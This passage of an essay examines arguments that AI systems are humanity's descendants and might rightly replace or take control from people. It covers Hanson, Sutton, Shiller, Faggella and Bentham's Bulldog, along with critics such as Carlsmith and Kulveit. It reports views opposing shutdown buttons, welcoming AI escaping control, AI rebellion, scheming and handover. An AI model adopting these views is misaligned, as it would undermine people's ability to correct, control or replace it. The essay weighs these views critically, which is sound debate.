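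This is a good argument against treating every difference in values as a threat. But new humans start as babies and don't act together against everyone else. The reader allows that things could go very badly if AI systems were warlike or formed a coalition against people. Carlsmith adds that having many AI systems instead of one would not by itself protect us. If none of them cared about people, and people had nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves, the systems would probably treat people badly.

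### What a floor would require of AI successors

To be above both floors, an AI successor would have to value something that people could recognise as worthwhile, and care enough about others not to torment or kill them. Most people's children meet these requirements. But if nobody could overrule the successor, it would be like Teresa's neighbour when he controls all ten units of effort. People would then need either its values to be much closer to their own than Joan's are to Teresa's, or the successor to keep leaving them room to live by their own values, even when its values favoured something else.

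Teresa doesn't ask for proof that her human descendants will be above the floor, and she can reasonably presume that most of them will be. Nearly all of the billions of people who have already lived valued things she would recognise. Her descendants will have the same kind of brain, and older people will bring them up. If one of them turns out like Höss, others can resist him, and he will eventually die.

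Much less of this applies to an AI successor. There are no earlier AI successors to judge it by, it would not have a human brain, and it need not die. Its training on human writing is some reason to expect its values to resemble ours, but a system can learn to describe kindness without being kind. Its developers would therefore have to show that its values really did resemble ours.

Good conduct in everyday tasks would not be enough to show shared values, because people and systems with very different values can agree about everyday cases. Better evidence would come from unfamiliar situations in which different values lead to different choices, and from occasions when the system could do harm unnoticed but doesn't. Even then, nobody could observe what a system would do with complete control of the world without giving it that control.

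Parents have a similar problem on a smaller scale and deal with it by giving a child power gradually. They let her go to the shop alone, later lend her the car, and take back the keys if she drives badly. People could extend an AI successor's powers in the same way while they could still withdraw them. But once it was too powerful to overrule, they would have to rely on what they had already learned about it.

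Asking for this evidence does not imply that AI systems have bad values. A farmer may refuse to leave his land to a stranger only because he doesn't know him. If the evidence were good enough, an AI successor might even be a safer heir than some humans. The presumption in favour of human descendants could also weaken if people began redesigning their children's brains.

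## The argument that AI systems are humanity's descendants and should be welcomed

Some writers think that AI systems are humanity's descendants and that people should welcome them as they do their other descendants. People don't ask a baby to prove that it will grow up with decent values, and these writers think it is just as wrong to ask this of AI systems. Robin Hanson has worked out this argument in the most detail, but the idea behind it is more than 150 years old.

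### From Butler to Sutton

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He ended by calling for war to the death against all machines.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully expected intelligent machines to take over from humanity, which would fade away like an aged parent. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the remark that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing such machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1994 essay that robots would inherit the earth, but that they would be our children.

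Moravec also expected the machines to share human goals and values. If he was right, people would find them easier to accept than Teresa found Joan, because there would be little to disagree about. It is harder to say whether people should welcome machines whose values differ from their own.

According to Truthdig, Richard Sutton considers succession to AI inevitable and says we should not resist it, though the machines might displace us from existence. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, replied in the same article that people like Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future and said he thinks this should be a crime.

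In 2025 Sutton explained his views to David A. Price, who wrote an essay on the AI industry's "cheerful apocalyptics." Landymore discusses the essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts it. In the excerpt, Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA.

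Few parents would want such a button, because pressing it would kill the child. Switching off an AI system need not destroy it, since its makers can usually start it again. Parents also have other ways to prevent harm, such as pulling a toddler out of the road or calling the police on a violent adult son. The police couldn't stop an AI successor strong enough to wipe out humanity, so people would have much more reason to want a button. Sutton's answer about DNA doesn't help either, because someone can object to the killing of everyone alive without thinking that DNA is sacred.

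### Hanson's argument

Hanson's case is meant to work even if AI systems come to have very strange values. He set it out in 2023 in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* and explained his terms in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Natural selection makes creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones.
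2. A descendant is any later thing that someone causes to resemble them, and that tends to cause more things like itself.
3. For at least ten thousand years, most of what shapes human behaviour and passes down the generations has been culture and not DNA.
4. AI systems are inheriting human culture, and will pass it on to the systems they help to build.
5. So AI systems are our descendants. They are not our rivals, because AI systems as capable as people do not exist yet.
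6. So fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake, and we should indulge them.

Hanson counts habits learned from parents as inheritance, along with genetic traits. On this view, if Joan picked up her mother's way of arguing at home, she inherited it, just as she inherited her eye colour. He thinks people are now passing on a great deal to AI systems in the way Joan's mother passed on her way of arguing, including friendship, music, law and democracy. In a 2012 comment on an essay about an "intelligence explosion", he was already arguing that the worries it raised depended little on how artificial our descendants would be.

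His definition covers some odd cases. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they are technically your descendants, though they soon stop moving. A computer virus you write is also your descendant, and so are the novels of an author who has read yours. Hanson therefore adds criteria. The descendants who most deserve indulgence are those that inherit more of your features, most need your support, do least harm to your other descendants, and are most likely to reproduce and spread in a wide range of circumstances. He thinks advanced AI systems will do unusually well by these criteria.

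Parents already follow the second criterion, since they often do most for the child who is struggling, but they don't follow the last one. Teresa would be just as glad of Peter if she learned that he could never have children. The third criterion matters most for AI, because a system that harmed human children would be harming Hanson's other descendants. By his own standard, an AI successor could deserve very little indulgence, and we couldn't tell how much it deserved without knowing how it would treat people.

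### What counts as a descendant

Several of Hanson's readers think he has stretched the word "descendant". One says that very few evolutionary biologists would accept his usage, because to them a descendant is biological offspring, or the offspring of offspring. Hanson replies that he is using the word literally. He treats evolution through DNA as a special case of a more general theory of selection, in which anything that inherits a tendency and can pass it on is a descendant.

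This dispute can't settle whether anyone has a reason to welcome AI systems, because neither definition picks out the descendants people are glad to have. The biologist's definition excludes an adopted daughter, even though her parents may be delighted with her, and Hanson's includes a kicked pebble, which nobody is delighted with.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) makes a more serious objection to the third step. It argues that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance that compete with each other. Genes pass through reproduction, while memes, elements of culture such as habits and beliefs, pass through imitation and teaching and can spread at the expense of their carriers' genes. The blog that published the essay also explains falling birth rates this way, since people who spend time and money acquiring and spreading ideas have less of both for children.

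The Catholic priesthood, for example, has passed from older men to younger men for centuries, though the Church requires nearly all priests to be celibate. It has been very successful as culture, but it has not helped priests pass on their genes. Similarly, if machines inherited human culture and left no room for human children, the culture might flourish while every human family died out. The essay concludes that people who protest against this are not making an evolutionary mistake, because they are defending one lineage against another.

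Hanson comes closest to replying in a conversation, retold by Lantz, with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and thinks it will probably destroy everything of value. Mowshowitz says that AI systems will never have our genes. Hanson answers that they could have our memes, including choices such as democracy over autocracy. This may be true, but it doesn't settle whether to favor our genes or our memes when the two conflict. Teresa may not care much about either. She wants Peter to be happy, which is different from wanting there to be many copies of her genes or opinions.

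### Whether AI systems will inherit human values

Hanson thinks companies have good reason to make AI systems act as though they share our values, since people will want to buy such systems. In Lantz's retelling, Hanson compares this to raising children. Adults pressure children to act as if they had their elders' values, and eventually the children acquire those values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that knowing how a mind was trained to behave is little help in predicting what it will want once it is powerful. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, but people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. An AI system trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting something that only resembles helpfulness, and might kill us to get it.

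Hanson objects that the same reasoning would predict that human descendants will kill anyone weaker than themselves, since they too will change through selection and training. He suspects that a mind's past training gives some indication of what it will want later. He also doubts that people must exert all their influence at the start, since they might have a long time to see how AI systems behave and reward them accordingly.

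Two of his readers disagree about how surprising the sucralose case is. One thinks it was predictable, because a brain with limited capacity will recognise food by a few simple features, such as sweetness, which other things can imitate. The other answers that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries from natural selection. Monks, for example, give up nearly everything that selection might lead us to expect people to want. Hanson may be right that we can learn something about a mind's later values from its training, but we would have to learn a lot that way before we could rely on it.

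The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives another reason to expect friendly AI systems. *The Selfish Machine?*, which he wrote with Friederich, responds to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In a passage that one of Hanson's readers quotes, Boudry compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and avoid those that bite people, so most dogs are friendly. Developers similarly choose which AI systems to build and release, and they mostly want cooperative ones.

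This helps Hanson's argument less than it might, because he wants people to give up much of this control. His Quillette essay describes the demand for totally aligned AI as a demand for eternal slavery or mind control, and he wants our artificial descendants to be free to choose what they become. If AI systems selected their own successors, they would lose the pressure that had kept them friendly, like dogs that had gone feral. Hanson expects them to keep passing down things like love and law. But he is most confident that our descendants will be well adapted to their circumstances, and being nice to people might not always be a good adaptation.

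Hanson says that he wouldn't mind much if AI systems escaped our control in the long run, because they are his descendants. He compares them to grandchildren who ignore their grandparents' instructions about the property they inherit. Mowshowitz replies that someone can be sad that a grandchild squandered a fortune without wishing that the grandchild had never been born, and asks how bad things would have to get before Hanson wished that nobody had built AI. Hanson finds it very hard to say, but admits that he would be disappointed if there were only uniformity in every direction, with nothing complex or interesting. He seems to want some minimum from his descendants, though a much lower one than most people want.

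### Descendants who are also rivals

Hanson's claim that AI systems are not rivals depends on timing. He imagines someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth, in case their descendants in space become more numerous and come back to kill everyone. Hanson thinks this reasoning is mistaken, because nobody lives in space yet and the people who will live there are our descendants too. He accepts that once both groups exist, it might make sense for each to favour its own side.

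This is awkward to accept for AI, because if people become wary only once very capable AI systems exist, it may be too late to do anything. In 2023 Hanson thought that AI was at least decades away from being able to replace people in most jobs, which would have left a lot of time. But Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco now think AI systems may be only months away from improving themselves, with each generation building the next.

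Hanson also makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space than other people's. Nearly everyone could claim this exception in the case of AI, because someone like Peter could move to Mars but can't become an AI system.

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that descendants' values have always changed and that ancestors nevertheless made great sacrifices for them. He expects AI systems to win their conflicts with us, as earlier descendants won theirs, and says people could prevent this only by acquiring unprecedented powers over their descendants. But most ancestors lost these conflicts by growing old and dying, and people do not usually expect their descendants to take their homes while they are still living in them.

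The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that the speed of change was the key factor. Aaronson thinks people can live with values that shift by 1% in each generation, even if the eventual result is very different, but that they would have much less influence over whatever replaced them in an abrupt takeover. Hanson has said of similar worries that he isn't sure why change should be measured by clock time rather than by how much the creatures involved experience. AI systems that thought very fast might fit a century's worth of events into a year, but Teresa would still experience only a year and would have to live with the results.

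Another defence is that AI systems may not all be on the same side. A reader of *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* notes that the world's cleverest people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't see themselves as a group and have no common cause. An AI system planning a rebellion would also risk exposure each time it told another system about it. If this is right, people would be less likely to face a united enemy, but they could still be badly hurt if the systems fought one another, as civilians often are in wars.

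Another problem with calling AI systems "our" descendants is that most people play no part in making them. Hanson can answer that the systems learn from everybody's culture. Suppose Teresa once wrote a recipe for a parish website and a company used it to train a model. By Hanson's definition, she may have contributed something to the model's ancestry, but so did millions of other people, and the model is no more like her than like them. Peter has inherited far more from her, so by Hanson's first criterion she should put him well ahead of the model.

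### What selection favours and what people have reason to do

Even if AI systems are descendants and natural selection favours indulging them, it does not follow that anyone should. In Lantz's retelling, Hanson answers that people often don't know what they fundamentally want, so a theory that predicts they want to favour their lineage may give them some reason to endorse doing so. But evolutionary theory can also explain why people want to eat too much sugar, and most of us think we have good reason not to. Hanson also thinks that creatures loyal to their lineage will win out over creatures loyal to their present form, because they are more willing to adapt. This prediction doesn't establish that we should want them to win out.

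Many people are afraid of strange AI systems, which is a further difficulty for Hanson because his theory implies that people should be inclined to indulge such systems. His explanation is that people instinctively treat future AIs as invaders, when they are really descendants. That is possible, since our ancestors never met anything like an AI system. But parental warmth towards an AI system might be a mistake for the same reason, so we can't use evolution to decide which feeling to trust.

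### The charge of prejudice

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes people's willingness to treat AI systems as "other" partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. As Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people who fear future AI systems more than future humans think the systems are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and take property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

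Carlsmith points out that some differences are worth fearing. It isn't bigoted to want to keep a neighbour who likes to murder people away from your babies. Ethics also has to draw lines somewhere, or we could not explain why someone may own a laptop but not a slave. He adds that the people most worried about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of AI systems and don't object to minds made of silicon.

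The charge therefore depends on whether the two beliefs are false. Hanson argues that AI systems will be more like us than people fear, because developers will design them to fit into human jobs and laws will constrain them as well as us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little argument for this. A system can do a person's job without having a person's values, and the laws that protect us may stop working if AI systems have most of the hard power.

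Hanson's other claim is that future humans will be less like us than people expect, and Carlsmith takes this more seriously. Suppose human values would drift, even without AI, until people had built a future we would consider worthless. Carlsmith thinks this would give anyone who wants the future to be good a reason to exert *more* influence over later humans, not a reason to stop worrying about AI.

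Hanson would probably call choosing the values of future AIs brainwashing our descendants. Carlsmith responds with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who only wants paperclips. You can divert the boulder to a different button that will instead create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. Doing so does not brainwash Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith grants that the worry is more serious for AI as developers now train it, because training does not create a mind from scratch.

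Carlsmith also examines Hanson's appeal to the ancient Greeks, which is that we are glad they did not make us more like them. One could say that Aristotle would have given up his defence of slavery if someone had explained to him why it was wrong, so preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily say this, because he doesn't think arguments had much to do with how values changed. He seems to hold that the Greeks would be horrified by our values even after careful reflection, and that we should follow their example and let our descendants' values change freely. Carlsmith asks why it would be good to bring about a future that would horrify us even after we fully understood it.

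He still feels some discomfort about controlling the values of people who come later, and thinks that those who work on AI should feel it too. Teresa may recognize this discomfort. She tried hard to make Joan a Catholic, but would have been ashamed to succeed by making Joan unable to think about anything else.

### Beside humans or instead of them

People could welcome AI systems as descendants and still insist that they live beside human ones, just as a couple can be delighted to have a second child without agreeing to give up the first. Hanson's own criteria support this, since they favour descendants who do the least harm to others. Successionism goes much further, holding that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI systems to replace humanity.

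Some positions fall in between. Teslo separates successionism from "handoverism", the idea that humanity should survive but let AI direct its future. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that talk of successionism hides another group, who want "posthumans" to replace our species but reject replacement by AI. They want to become the posthumans themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers.

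| Outcome | What happens to people | Who controls the future | Closest case in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems live beside people | They go on living and having children | People keep at least a large share of control | Welcoming another child |
| Handover | They go on living and having children | AI systems | Signing the house over to an heir, with no way to get it back |
| Transformation | They become something else | The transformed people | Growing up to be very different from one's parents |
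| Replacement | They die out | AI systems | Giving up one's own children so that others can have the house |

Most of what we know about families concerns making room for new children. Parents do this for adopted children and stepchildren too, and are often glad they did. Some parents also sign over their property, but those who do so too early, or to the wrong child, can deeply regret it. Parents who love their children do not agree to give them up because someone else's are more talented, and most of us would think something was wrong with them if they did.

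### Better lives and a brighter flame

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller defends replacing humanity with artificial creatures, though he doesn't claim that AI systems are our children. He argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. We may one day be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, and so give them much better lives than human beings have. If so, Shiller thinks we should arrange for our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

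Replacing humans with AI systems need not involve killing anyone, since people could stop having children. But that would be a considerable loss for everyone who wants children or grandchildren. The argument also assumes that we have a strong reason to create happy creatures, and not only to make existing creatures happy. If we never built Shiller's creatures, none of them would be worse off, so someone like Nina Panickssery could still put her own kind first.

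The AI market researcher Daniel Faggella is more concerned with the future of minds in general. In his podcast series "Worthy Successor", he asks guests what kind of intelligence would deserve to steer the future after humanity. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he interviews Hanson, who warns that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and may collapse and give way to one that adapts better.

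In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel describes it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it now. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have forms of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he thinks we should perhaps let it.

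Faggella's torch comparison doesn't really support replacement, because one torch can light another without going out. Conscious AI systems could spread through the galaxy while people went on living here. It would also be a disaster if AI systems replaced humanity and turned out not to be conscious, and we don't yet know how to test whether they are. One AI researcher at the event told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in some sense. But a library also holds human writing, so by this reasoning it would preserve the human spirit nearly as well.

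### The case for a handoff

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more careful case for giving AI control. They wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, but it gives their own view, not Forethought's. The blogger wants people to survive but thinks AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. They expect AI to become more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with events that move too quickly for people.

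The systems they have in mind would think hard about ethics and change their values when they found good reasons. Bentham's Bulldog considers this essential because small moral errors could waste most of the future's potential value. For example, philosophers disagree about whether creating an enormous number of people whose lives are only just worth living would be good. On one plausible theory, that could be the best possible future, and on another it could be worse than nothing, so a civilisation that followed the wrong theory might lose nearly all the value it could have had.

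They compare three futures. In the best one, someone works out the correct values and uses the universe's resources accordingly. In the second, resources go towards a compromise between reasonable moral views. In the third, nobody aims at any moral goal, much as happens today. They guess that the second would have less than 10% of the value of the first, and the third less than 10% of the value of the second, or less than 1% of the value of the first. They expect humans to produce the third, and a successful handoff to produce the first if there are moral facts or the second if there aren't.

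These are only guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If an unguided future were worth half as much as the best one, and a handoff had a fair chance of going disastrously wrong, the gamble would look much worse. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving control to a badly aligned AI would be terrible, and wants strong evidence before any handoff that the systems are not scheming, are very good at philosophy, and have stable values but remain willing to revise them. Bentham's Bulldog also wants the systems to prove themselves first on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

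Supporters of a handoff to AI argue that it is less strange than it sounds by comparing it to leaving the world to future generations. People support this even though they expect to disagree with those generations about some things, and they would mostly oppose freezing today's values. But people have little choice about leaving the world to the young, and if one generation does badly, the next can try to put things right. Bentham's Bulldog also compares a handoff to electing representatives. Voters can remove a representative they come to dislike, but it is hard to see how they would remove a superintelligence.

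Bentham's Bulldog offers a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for other galaxies, so they might lose very little that they care about. This would be much easier to accept than giving up control of everything, provided people could trust the AI systems to keep the agreement after becoming far more powerful than humans.

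The argument also relies on a low opinion of people. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that most people would not care much about the suffering of wild animals even if an AI system told them it was extremely important, so it is safer not to leave the decision to them. Bentham's Bulldog may be right about wild animals. But Joan got only one vote when she grew up, and she would not have gotten more for being good at arguing.

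### Critics of successionism

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain why such views might spread whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will make their achievements obsolete, and they would like to be on the winning side of history. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort by letting them see the replacement of humanity as a triumph that they are helping to bring about. Kulveit thinks people can build such an ideology partly from the idea that AI systems are our children.

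One reader objected to explaining why opponents believe something before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. The complaint is fair, because Hanson's argument would be no weaker however many engineers found it comforting. Kulveit's explanation is more useful to people already drawn to successionism, since it gives them a reason to check whether they would find the arguments as good if they worked in a different industry.

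In an appendix, Kulveit objects directly that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then write as if this showed that the kinds we are likely to get soon would be good. He would rather humanity became much wiser before it considered handing anything over. He also warns that AI systems may get better at persuasion without getting better at moral philosophy. Some versions of ChatGPT have already convinced users that they deserve rights, and he doubts that anybody would want those versions to run the future. This is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog too, because a system might impress the philosophers who tested it whether it had made real moral discoveries or was merely persuasive.

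He also objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Neither would be needed if people freely changed their minds, but there is little sign of this yet. Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) says that even a handover in which people survive is extremely unpopular with the public. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover, and her view that support is higher still inside AI companies. At the end of November 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, denied that he or the company supported handing over control. Williams thinks Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise.

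Samuel's main objection to successionism is to the claim that AI systems would be more valuable than people. She asks to whom they would be more valuable. Like Bernard Williams, she thinks that human beings are valuable to human beings and not to the cosmos. This objection works better against Faggella than against Shiller, who can reply that the artificial creatures' lives would be valuable to the creatures themselves. Even then, it would not follow that people had to value those lives above their own children's.

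Samuel agrees with the successionists that we shouldn't expect humans to look the same in a thousand or a million years. Humans have always changed, and even the switch to farming altered the shape of our jaws. Someone who rejects replacement by AI still has to decide which changes to their human descendants they would accept, and Samuel doesn't think it's enough to say that people should stay as they are.
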